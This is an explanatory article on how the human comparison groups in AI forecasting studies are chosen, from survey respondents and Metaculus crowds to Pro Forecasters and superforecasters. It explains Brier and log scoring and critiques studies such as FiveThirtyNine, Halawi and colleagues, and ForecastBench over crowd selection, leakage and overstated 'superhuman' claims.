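# How human baseline groups are chosen when AI forecasting skill is claimed

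## What a human baseline is and how forecasts are scored

A human baseline is a set of forecasts by people that researchers compare with an AI system's forecasts. Forecasting here means assigning a probability to a possible future event, such as a party winning an election, a central bank cutting rates or a company filing to go public by March. Since 2023, researchers, companies and forecasting websites have put such questions to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the answers with those of people. Some report that AI now forecasts about as well as people do, or as well as the best people. How much such a claim means depends a good deal on who the people are, because they can be survey respondents who have never made a forecast or a paid team with years of scored predictions.

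Researchers need people in the comparison because a forecasting score means little by itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that a forecaster who gets 85% of questions right could be brilliant or useless, depending on the questions, and that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is no achievement. He suggests comparing forecasters with each other and including some groups whose ability readers already have a rough sense of, such as ordinary members of the public or CIA analysts. This works only to the extent that readers have that sense, and few have much intuition about the median user of a forecasting website.

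### Questions and scores

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a running benchmark of AI forecasters, defines a forecasting question as one that asks for a probabilistic prediction of a future event. To be usable, the question also needs a date and a written rule for deciding the answer. Applying that rule once the outcome is known is called resolution. In a typical case from *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), a report by the large forecasting website Metaculus on one of its AI tournaments, a question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026 resolved Yes. Another, on the average US gasoline price in April, resolved at $4.103, based on government figures. Resolution can fail, and Metaculus annulled 30 of that tournament's 327 questions.

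For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A forecast's Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

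The original version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so every score is twice what it would be if only the error for "yes" were counted. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes this scale as running from 0 to 2, with a 50% forecast scoring 0.5. Much of the older tournament research uses it, so its scores look twice as bad as those recent AI benchmarks would give the same forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as the two-part sum but mistakenly gives 0.16 for a 60% forecast that came true, when its formula gives 0.32.

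Neither version adjusts for how hard the questions are. A forecaster who knows and reports the true chance p of every event will have an average Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 on questions where p is 60% and less than 0.05 where p is 95%. A much worse forecaster who says 80% on all of the 95% questions will average 0.07, and will look more than three times as good as the perfect forecaster who answered the 60% questions. In late 2024, the average score of Metaculus's bots (AI systems entered in a forecasting tournament) against a fixed even-odds standard got worse from one quarter to the next. Metaculus believed the bots had improved, and attributed the drop to its decision to ask more uncertain questions.

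The remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus does this with a head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that A and B gave to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a team of bots says 60%, a team of people says 80%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.80), or about −29. Zero means the two did equally well. On an easy question both sides give the right answer a high probability and the ratio stays close to 1, so difficulty mostly cancels out.

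Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. Scored head-to-head, the 99.9% forecast gains about 0.9 points if the event happens and loses about 230 if it doesn't. In a contest of a hundred questions, one such loss lowers the forecaster's average by 2.3 points, which can be enough to change who scores higher.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who forecast the same question. It is the average difference between the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and the logarithm of the probability each of the others gave, multiplied by 100. The scores on any question therefore sum to zero, and a positive score means that a forecaster did better than the others on average.

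How impressive a peer score is therefore depends on how skilled the other forecasters are. On the main Metaculus site, the community prediction has an average peer score of 14.8. It combines the forecasts of all users who answered a question and gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus cautions that a good score in a tournament full of bots means something different, because the competitors have a different level of skill. Academic researchers also adjust scores for question difficulty. One method that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe takes a forecaster's Brier score on a question, subtracts the average for all forecasters on that question, and divides by the spread, so the result also depends on who else answered.

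The Brier and logarithmic scores are both "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as one that awards the probability placed on the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast is 17%, but the Metaculus FAQ shows that under this rule a forecaster would average 0.80 by saying 5% and only 0.72 by saying 17%.

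### Who the humans are

Five kinds of group supply nearly all the human forecasts in AI comparisons, and they differ most in how a person gets in.

The public sample is the least selective baseline. Karger and colleagues surveyed people with little or no forecasting experience and took the median of their answers. Such a sample selects mostly for willingness to take surveys, since nobody checks whether participants have made accurate forecasts before. Beating it is worth knowing about but is a low bar, because it shows only that a system does better than casual guesses by people with no particular stake in the answer.

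Users of a forecasting site select themselves. They sign up because they enjoy forecasting, they build up a public record, and they choose their own questions, so the crowd on any question leans toward people who thought they had something to add. (Atanasov and Himmelstein list the choice of which questions to answer as a possible signal of skill.) Comparisons usually use the community prediction rather than a typical user's forecast, and a combined forecast is usually better than most of the forecasts that go into it. By Metaculus' account, the community prediction has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. An AI system that matches "the Metaculus community" therefore forecasts far better than a typical Metaculus user.

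Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, first in a US government contest that ran from 2011 to 2015. *How should policymakers use forecasting?*, Harvard Kennedy School's write-up of a talk, calls them in effect the benchmark for human forecasting. People now use the word loosely for anyone very good at forecasting, but strictly it is a trademark of Good Judgment, a company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock cofounded. The company has a network of nearly 200 superforecasters, according to its page *Who are the Superforecasters?* It recruits new members from its public site, where a person must answer at least 100 questions to be considered.

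Metaculus pays a group of Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom it picks for their track record on the site and for a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. Alexander's essay had called the Pros "top professional superforecasters". Good Judgment's Warren Hatch objected in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (July 2026) that they are not superforecasters, because he sees superforecasting as a specific process in which trained people work as a team. Metaculus replied that it chooses Pros on records of several years. Every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, the median Pro has over 900, and the site estimates that every current Pro has ranked in its top 0.1%. On length of record, the Pros look at least as well vetted as superforecasters. But these records don't show which group is more accurate, since the two groups earned them on different questions against different rivals.

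The last group is traders on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Anyone with money can join. Traders who stake more have more influence on the price, which favors people with capital and confidence. In the longer run it also favors accurate traders, because bad ones run out of money. Market prices are also becoming a less purely human baseline because AI systems now trade too. Astral Codex Ten reports that by mid-2026 they were betting on hundreds of markets a week.

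Domain experts are mostly missing from this list, partly because no one is an expert on everything in a question set that runs from Nepali elections to aircraft deliveries. Credentials have also predicted accuracy poorly. Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish expertise, which a résumé can show, from forecasting skill, which only a scored record can show. They list five families of skill predictors roughly in order of how strongly each relates to accuracy, and expertise comes last. In Tetlock's earlier study of 284 political experts, who made some 82,000 predictions, many did worse than chance. So leaving experts out probably doesn't make the human baseline much weaker on broad question sets. It might on a narrow technical topic, where a comparison with generalists is little evidence of how an AI would compare with experts.

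### Where superforecasters came from

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran the contest that produced the first superforecasters. Five university teams competed to forecast geopolitical events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. Mellers and colleagues report that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

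These volunteers were well educated and unusually keen. A superforecaster interviewed in Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) recalled an email headed "Philip Tetlock requests your help", which appealed to people who wanted to improve their forecasting and take part in research. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 83% of those who signed up were men, 74% were US citizens, and more than half had postgraduate training. Each season lasted about nine months and covered over 100 questions. At the end of it, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them together in elite teams for the next season. Because they were chosen from this pool, superforecasters were a much more selective group than the top 2% of the public.

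Choosing people this way selects for luck as well as skill, because the top scorers in a season tend to have had both. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the extreme case, in which so many chimps pick stocks by throwing darts that one of them picks a spectacular winner by chance. The top scorers keep their skill the next season but not their luck, so their average score should fall back toward everyone else's. This is regression to the mean, and it applies as much to the top ten bots on a leaderboard as to the top 2% of volunteers.

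Superforecasters' accuracy fell less from year to year than one would expect. The original paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), says they defied regression toward the mean two years in a row. Kokotajlo reports some regression, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

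The 70% figure is higher than a correlation of 0.65 would suggest. If scores followed a bell curve, that correlation would mean that the top 2% lose about a third of their lead the following year, and that only a little over a quarter of them finish in the top 2% again. Part of the gap may come from scores that don't follow a bell curve, or from the exact rule for keeping the title. But the most likely explanation is that the project changed these people's circumstances as soon as it picked them, by giving them able teammates. Teams in the project were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, say that superforecasters became more accurate with these changes, and conclude only that skill explains their results "at least in part". The 2015 paper describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created.

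The evidence that superforecasters stay accurate comes from people who worked in teams, revised their forecasts often and answered geopolitical questions within a year or so of being chosen. It doesn't necessarily apply to the same people working alone, on other kinds of question, a decade later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) makes roughly this criticism of a 2024 survey of superforecasters, who by its account worked largely alone and did little updating. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but data from its own project support this criticism. Whoever the forecasters are, they have to make new forecasts for the baseline, because their past record includes the luck that helped get them chosen.

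The project's results also show roughly how much the choice of group matters. According to figures from Tetlock that Kokotajlo quotes, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the simple crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat the ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. An AI system could easily score between two of these groups, and its makers could then report either a win or a loss depending on which group they chose. A group's label also doesn't guarantee its rank. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a tournament in which one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team.

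The best-known result shows how easily the description of a group changes from one account to another. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market of analysts by "25 or 30 percent". These seem to be the same finding. If so, it compares one group's combined forecast with another group's market price, and some of the difference may come from the method of combining forecasts rather than from the people.

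### The choices behind a comparison

Hatch asks for a contest in which people and AI systems answer identical questions over the same period, with equal access to information and one set of scoring rules. Metaculus agrees with the standard and says it has met it every quarter since 2024. Even so, somebody has to settle the details, and each of them can move the result:

- Who the people are, how they got in, and whether anyone picked them on past scores.
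- How many of them there are. Metaculus uses ten Pros, while a site crowd can be far larger and can change from question to question.
- Which questions they answer. The Good Judgment Project's contest used questions where a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, which leaves more room for skill to show than a set full of near-certainties.
- What they know and how long they have. In the spring 2026 tournament the Pros had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had the last hour and a half of that window and could not see the Pros' forecasts.
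- How the organizers turn many answers into one, whether by a median, a weighted average or a market price, and whether they do the same for the AI side.
- When the people made their forecasts. A group that answered in 2024 had different news to work from than a model that answers in 2026, and usually different questions as well.

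## Early studies against volunteer crowds on Metaculus

The first human baseline for language models was the volunteer crowd, probably because it was free. Metaculus publishes its community prediction, so researchers could get human forecasts on hundreds of questions without recruiting anyone. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 relied on crowds of this kind. The models they tested are long obsolete, so their scores don't show what AI can do now, but later claims and the objections to them followed the same pattern.

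### One model in a live tournament

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023. They used the 23 of its 51 questions that had yes-or-no answers, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 had no access to current news beyond the background text Metaculus supplied with each question. It forecast each question only once. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each forecast against the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

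In the tournament, 843 people made at least one forecast. But when the researchers recorded the human median, the typical question had only 37 forecasters, about 4% of the entrants.

Even so, the crowd was much more accurate than GPT-4. Its average Brier score was 0.07, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4 (lower is better), and the difference was significant in a t-test (p = 0.003). The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, even though the researchers included the crowd's median forecast in its prompt on some questions.

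Schoenegger and Park concluded that GPT-4 "significantly underperforms" the median forecasts of the human crowd, which was the comparison they had tested. They also objected to their own design because it compared a single forecast with a combination of many, and combining forecasts usually helps.

### A crowd of models

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) tested a crowd of models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They put each question to twelve models three times and took the median of all the answers. Only three of the models could search the internet. The human forecasts came from the next Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 entrants, again counting anyone who forecast at least once. The study used 31 yes-or-no questions. The researchers queried the models within 48 hours of a question opening. They recorded the human median on the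 same day, or at the end of the second day if they had queried the models on the first. They do not report how many people had answered each question by then.

The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, and a t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.850). The paper's subtitle says the models' predictions "rival human crowd accuracy", and the abstract of a later version, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, calls them "statistically indistinguishable" from the crowd's.

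That describes the test accurately but is weak evidence of parity. With only 31 questions, the test could have missed quite a large difference. The published standard deviations (0.12 for the models, 0.19 for the humans) imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from the humans being better by about 0.09 to the models being better by about 0.07. The human crowd's score differed by only 0.06 from the score for always answering 50%. The test also treated the two sets of scores as independent samples, although both sides had answered the same questions. A question-by-question comparison would usually be more sensitive.

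Schoenegger and colleagues did test for equivalence directly, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They found that the two crowds differed by less than 0.081, but warned that this margin was "quite wide". FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the same margin would make the human crowd equivalent to always forecasting 50%. It would also make superforecasters, who scored 0.146, equivalent to the general run of participants on Good Judgment's public site, who scored 0.195. This objection is simple arithmetic and is correct, although FutureSearch declares a conflict of interest because it sells AI forecasting and cheap superhuman forecasters would make much of its work obsolete.

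The AI side scored 0.20 in both tournaments, while the human crowd's score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19. That change alone turned a clear defeat for AI into a claim of parity. The second crowd was not necessarily less skilled, because the questions were different. If the second set was harder, the AI side's 0.20 was a better performance than its 0.20 on the first. GPT-4 on its own improved from 0.20 to 0.15. Neither paper's data can explain why the crowd's score changed so much more than the AI side's.

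Part of the reason may be that, on 15 of the 31 questions, the researchers recorded the second crowd's median before Metaculus had shown participants the community prediction. For a second experiment in the same paper, they recorded the median after people had seen the community prediction and had time to revise, and they say these forecasts were more accurate. When the models were shown this later median, GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. A plain average of the model's forecast and the human one did slightly better than either model's updated forecast, so the models were not making the best use of the human forecasts.

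GPT-4's score of 0.15 was nominally better than the human crowd's 0.19, but some of that lead was probably luck, because GPT-4 had the best score of twelve models on 31 questions.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that a crowd of models falls well short of a prediction market, and attributes the difference between that finding and this result to the human baseline. It likens the human panel to its models, describing both as generalists who answer at the same time, do not interact and have no special stake in accuracy. This is a little unfair to Metaculus users, who compete for prizes and can revise their forecasts, but it reasonably describes a median taken within a couple of days, before many people have had reason to revise.

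### A larger test, and a choice of questions

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a more elaborate system and tested it on many more questions. The system wrote search queries, collected and summarized news articles, and used two versions of GPT-4 to produce six forecasts. It then combined them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values. In this backtest, the outcomes were already known, and the researchers tried to keep them from the system. The system forecast 914 yes-or-no questions that had opened in June 2023 or later, each at up to five dates, using only news from before each date.

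The "human crowd" that Halawi and colleagues used combined five separate crowds, each from a different forecasting site. Of the 914 questions, 275 came from Metaculus, 597 from Polymarket and Manifold, where the crowd's forecast is a market price, and 42 from two smaller sites. Halawi and colleagues removed markets with little activity but do not say how many people answered each question. In their raw data, the average Metaculus question had about 72 forecasts, including repeat forecasts by the same person.

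The crowds forecast more accurately than the system, scoring 0.149 to its 0.179 (lower is better). On the Metaculus questions alone, the crowds scored 0.104 and the system 0.134, the same gap. The researchers report a standard error of 0.003 for each overall score instead of a formal test, which makes the overall gap about seven times its own standard error. They caution that these standard errors are probably too small, because forecasts on the same question at different dates are not independent. But the true standard errors would have to be more than three times as large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

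Whether this is "approaching human-level" depends on the starting point. The best model without search or fine-tuning scored 0.208, so the system had closed about half the distance to the crowds. FutureSearch considered the paper by far the best of those it criticized, but noted that Halawi and colleagues call a lead of 0.02 over always saying 50% a "large margin" and then present a deficit of 0.03 as being near the crowd. The phrase may also understate the system's skill, since a system that falls a little short of a crowd could still be better than a typical user. The study did not score individual users, so its results can't show whether this system was.

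Their abstract adds that "in some settings" the system surpasses the crowd. It did so when it was allowed to choose which forecasts to make. On a separate set of older questions, the researchers had noticed that it did relatively well under three conditions: when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, at the first three of the five dates, and when the search found at least five relevant articles. They then counted only the forecasts on the test questions that met these conditions.

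| Forecasts counted | Share of all forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three dates | 66% | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| At least five articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system trailed the crowd by 0.030 overall but led it by 0.007 when all three conditions were met. Halawi and colleagues call this lead significant because it is more than 1.5 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two, and the lead is only about 1.1 standard errors after accounting for the uncertainty in both scores. Most of the system's advantage on the older questions also disappeared on the test questions. When the crowd was unsure, the system's lead fell from 0.047 on the older questions (0.199 against 0.246) to 0.002 on the test questions.

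A bigger problem is that this is a different test from answering every question. The first condition uses the crowd's forecasts to exclude questions on which the crowd was confident. The crowd had done best against the system on those questions, because the system rarely gave very low probabilities even when the evidence was strong. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the models to hedge. The crowd was unsure about the remaining questions and scored 0.247 on them, barely better than answering 50% every time, which makes it a weak baseline.

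Also, only the model could choose which questions to forecast. The crowd has a forecast on every question in the set and had no chance to drop its worst topics. Halawi and colleagues defend the setup by pointing out that human forecasters pick their questions too, but that applies to individuals rather than to the crowd. The selection rule also depends on the crowd forecast, so no one could apply it without one.

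The researchers chose the conditions on one set of questions and tested them on another, which is much better than searching the test results for a flattering subset, but they do not report preregistering any of it. *Forecasting with LLMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares this paper with *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, notes that only the latter was preregistered. Selective answering can show where an AI might add something to a crowd. Here the system did add a little, since an average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146 on the full test set, against 0.149 for the crowd alone.

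### The "superhuman" bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety released FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot made from GPT-4o, a search engine and a carefully written prompt. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared it with the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions that had already resolved. They do not say how many people had answered each question. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

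Brier scores are more informative because they also take account of how confident each forecast was. The bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The team then adjusted the bot's forecasts, but not the crowd's, with Platt scaling, which corrects probabilities using a logistic curve fitted to past results. This improved the bot's score to 0.0934 and put it ahead of the crowd. Both differences are tiny. If the backtest was sound, it would have been fair to say that the bot was about as accurate as the crowd on these questions.

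The team called the bot superhuman because it performs about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, which they consider "for the most part superhuman". In the limitations, they explain that they mean "around crowd level in accuracy", not better in every respect. Their reasoning is coherent, and a good crowd does beat nearly all of its members. But most readers will take "superhuman" to mean better than the best people, and the team had not compared the bot with Pros or superforecasters. They also write that the bot does better than experienced individual forecasters, but the announcement gives no individual's score.

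FutureSearch proposed a stricter definition, under which a superhuman forecaster must consistently beat the crowd on a large random sample of questions from a good site. A commenter objected that this bar was unfairly high because the crowd is already superhuman. Both definitions are usable, but the bot did not come close to meeting FutureSearch's, since its lead was only 0.002 and depended on Platt scaling.

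### Leakage

A backtest's reliability depends on how well it prevents leakage, which occurs when the AI gets information from after the forecast date. This can happen through the model's training data or through search, and it makes the system look better at forecasting than it is.

To keep later information from the bot, Phan and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and limited its searches to articles published before a given date. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, a commenter tested the search limit on one of the team's own examples, a question about whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. Google dated the first result August 2022, matching the publication tag in the page's code, but the publisher had kept editing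 the article and its text included updates from April 19, 2024. A filter based on publication dates would have passed the whole article to the bot, including those updates.

After a tip from another user, the same commenter found that the bot's code did check for tags showing when an article was last updated. The commenter doubted that these tags were reliable, but the check might have excluded this particular article. Search ranking is harder to fix. If an event happens, articles that predicted it attract more readers and rise in the results above those that dismissed it. The selection of articles therefore reveals something about the outcome, even if none of them has been edited since publication.

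Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier paper, then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all of which had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, a gap of 0.054, which is about as large as the gap between the bot and always saying 50%. This was an informal replication that Halawi posted on social media, and one commenter found the result so bad that they wanted someone else to check the method before trusting it. These questions were also harder than the original ones, judging by the crowd's score of 0.095 on the original set, which may partly explain the bot's poor result. But a system that really matched the crowd should have stayed much closer to it on either set. Halawi also disputed the training cutoff, because GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the House in late October 2023, and the Metaculus data included a question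 about this. This objection is less serious than the failed replication, because a model trained on data up to the end of October would know it too, and one question out of 177 hardly matters.

In the announcement, the team does not answer the objections about edited articles or ranking, but it concedes that the bot does poorly on very recent events and that its probabilities are not always consistent. A LessWrong user found that the bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance of having one before 2040, which is impossible because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in its live tournament and offered to pay for the computing. Live questions avoid the problems with edited articles and ranking because nobody knows the answers yet.

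Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, list many forms of leakage and urge caution about claims that AI matches or exceeds human forecasters. Later backtests, including that of a system called AIA Forecaster, are open to the same problem. Halawi and colleagues had also run a backtest with Google News among their sources, but they took more precautions. For example, they tested their models on 20 events from after the training cutoff and found no knowledge of any of them. They also chose forecast dates without reference to when a question resolved, since an early resolution often means that the event happened. Any leakage that remained would have helped their system, which still lost to the crowd. Leakage is therefore a much smaller threat to their main finding than to a claim that AI matches or exceeds human forecasters.

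### Who is in a volunteer crowd

Metaculus users choose which questions to forecast, so the members of the "Metaculus crowd" change from one question to the next. A question about a US election may draw hundreds of people, while one about Indian air quality may draw a few dozen, who may know the subject unusually well. The commenter who found FutureSearch's standard too high also pointed out that the site as a whole attracts unusually enthusiastic forecasters, but thought it fair to use enthusiastic humans as the comparison group for a claim of human-level performance.

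Volunteers also vary in how much effort they make. One may spend an evening on a question and another half a minute, and the site does not require either to update their forecast. A forecast made in the first week and then forgotten can stay in the pool after the news has changed. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a question on whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before May 2023, on which the crowd's forecast went from 79% to about 65% and back up to 73% within four days. A forecast on that question could be out of date by the next morning. Metaculus partly corrects for this by giving more weight to recent forecasts, and Good Judgment's public site drops older ones.

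So the strength of the baseline depends on when researchers record the crowd's forecast. A median from the first two days reflects only early forecasters, few of whom will have updated. A community prediction from late in a question's life includes weeks of news and revisions. Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd on their older questions at the first three dates and lost at the last two. One of FutureSearch's commenters concluded that if a crowd is strong partly because it keeps up with the news, an AI that matches it by reading that morning's articles is less impressive than "superhuman" suggests.

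Newer models soon did better against this baseline. Lu (2025) tested them on 464 Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* and found that the best had Brier scores that "ostensibly surpass the human crowd". The same models still did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

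## ForecastBench's 2024 surveys of the public and of superforecasters

Researchers can't choose who joins a volunteer crowd or which questions it answers. In July 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, paid a sample of 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer questions from ForecastBench, its benchmark for AI forecasters. Later claims that AI has overtaken the public, or caught up with superforecasters, are mostly based on the forecasts these two groups made over about ten days that month.

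### The questions

ForecastBench has two types of question. Market questions come from four forecasting sites (Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), so each already has a market price or a crowd forecast. One market question was whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035. For each market question, a forecaster gives a single probability for the final outcome.

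Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from public databases of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices, weather and Wikipedia tables. Forecasters give eight probabilities for each question, one for each of eight dates from a week to ten years away. A typical question asked whether the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, France, would be higher on each date than on July 21, 2024. Some of these forecasts take little skill, since one of the dates was in January, when Abbeville is normally colder than in July.

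Good Judgment objects that the line between the two types is blurred, since a climate database can settle a later market question on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The subject matter does overlap, but only market questions come with somebody else's forecast, which is an important difference. The company's more serious objection is that these are not the questions decision-makers ask. If superforecasters do best on novel political events, questions about share prices and chess ratings may not show their full skill.

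To build the question set for AI models, Karger and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from a bank of 6,435. Half were single questions, and half were pairs of those questions, for which a forecaster gives the probability of every combination of answers. They aimed to take equal numbers from each source, so a database with 52 questions got roughly as many places as one with 3,220. They then drew 200 of the single questions for people to answer, leaving out the pairs because superforecasters' time is expensive.

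The conference slides by Karger and colleagues divide the 200 questions into 100 market and 100 dataset questions, but the real split was slightly uneven. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) counted 90 market questions. The published results fit that count better, because they include 422 scores on dataset questions at four dates each. That requires at least 106 dataset questions, so there were at most 94 market questions. The uneven split makes little difference to the overall scores, which weight the two types equally.

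### How each group took part

Karger and colleagues recruited the public sample through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, and through Facebook advertisements. Participants first took a short survey with questions about themselves and a few forecasting and comprehension tasks. The researchers excluded some participants for suspicious behavior, such as answering very fast or sending many submissions from one internet address. They don't mention excluding anyone for forecasting badly.

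The main survey took about an hour and contained 20 randomly chosen questions, which allowed three minutes per question. Each dataset question needed eight probabilities, with a box for explaining each one. Someone with ten or eleven dataset questions had to give between 90 and 100 probabilities in total, with roughly 40 seconds for each.

The researchers invited the superforecasters directly, based on their records, and gave them nine days to respond. Each superforecaster received 20 random questions from the same 200. The researchers also asked them to list their search terms and the web pages they had found useful. Halfway through, the superforecasters could start answering optional extra questions.

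| | Public sample | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| How they got in | Online recruitment, with checks for suspicious answers | Invitation based on past accuracy |
| Questions per person | 20, assigned at random | 20 assigned, plus others they chose |
| Answers per question | At least 40, average 49 | At least 3, average 8 |
| Time | About an hour | Nine days |
| Guaranteed pay | $5 for the first survey, $10 for the main one | $1,000 |
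| Bonus for accuracy | In the first survey only | Yes |
| Contact with other participants | None described | Yes, in the second half |

For each forecast, the researchers took the median of the group's answers and scored that. Neither human score therefore belongs to any individual.

Both groups also saw the crowd's forecast from July 12 on market questions. The main results table leaves the "information provided" column blank for people, but a screenshot of the public survey shows a Metaculus forecast of 29% above the answer box. Dominus found superforecasters citing these crowd forecasts in their reasoning.

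### Whether the superforecasters worked alone

The study's design doesn't match Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters were "working largely alone, with minimal updating". The superforecasters worked alone for only the first four or five of the nine days. Karger and colleagues then moved them into a group stage, where they could read each other's forecasts and reasoning, discuss each question and revise their answers.

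The superforecasters appear to have made substantial use of the group stage. They gave an average of eight answers to each of 200 questions, or about 41 answers per person, twice as many as the researchers had assigned. The extra questions became available only in the group stage, so about half of all the answers probably came from people who had picked the question themselves and could see what others had said about it.

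Karger and colleagues don't report how many comments people wrote or how often they changed a forecast, so there may have been little revision in practice. Good Judgment has a stronger complaint if it is objecting that the process offered much less than a full season on a team. The 2024 group had a few days, some questions had only three answers, and nobody could change a forecast after July 21, though the same limit applied to the AI models. My best guess is that an established team would have beaten the 2024 median, and that 39 people with no contact would have done worse.

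### The 2024 results

The table gives Brier scores, on which lower is better. The best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

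The superforecasters beat both the public and the best model, with p below 0.001 in each case. Karger and colleagues calculated these p-values by repeatedly resampling the questions and checking how often the difference in scores disappeared. This method compares forecasters question by question, so it can detect a difference even though the 95% confidence intervals for the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude (0.099 to 0.146) overlap.

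The test treats questions as independent, which probably makes the p-values too small, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, every 90-day dataset forecast concerned October 19, 2024, so one large move in share prices could have decided many questions. Claude did better than the superforecasters at that date, scoring 0.151 to their 0.172, and worse at the other three. Still, the superforecasters led on both types of question, and they did so against the best performer among 17 models, most of which the researchers had tried with several prompts. Choosing the best of so many entries favors the AI side, because a top score can be partly luck, so the superforecasters' lead is hard to dismiss.

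The tie between the public and Claude is more fragile because it depends on giving the two question types equal weight. Claude did better on dataset questions and the public did better on market questions, and with equal weighting the two differences cancelled out. But there were 422 dataset scores and only 76 market scores. If every score had counted the same, Claude would have led, with about 0.133 to the public's 0.143 (lower is better). Equal weighting is still a reasonable choice, since the dataset scores include up to four for the same question.

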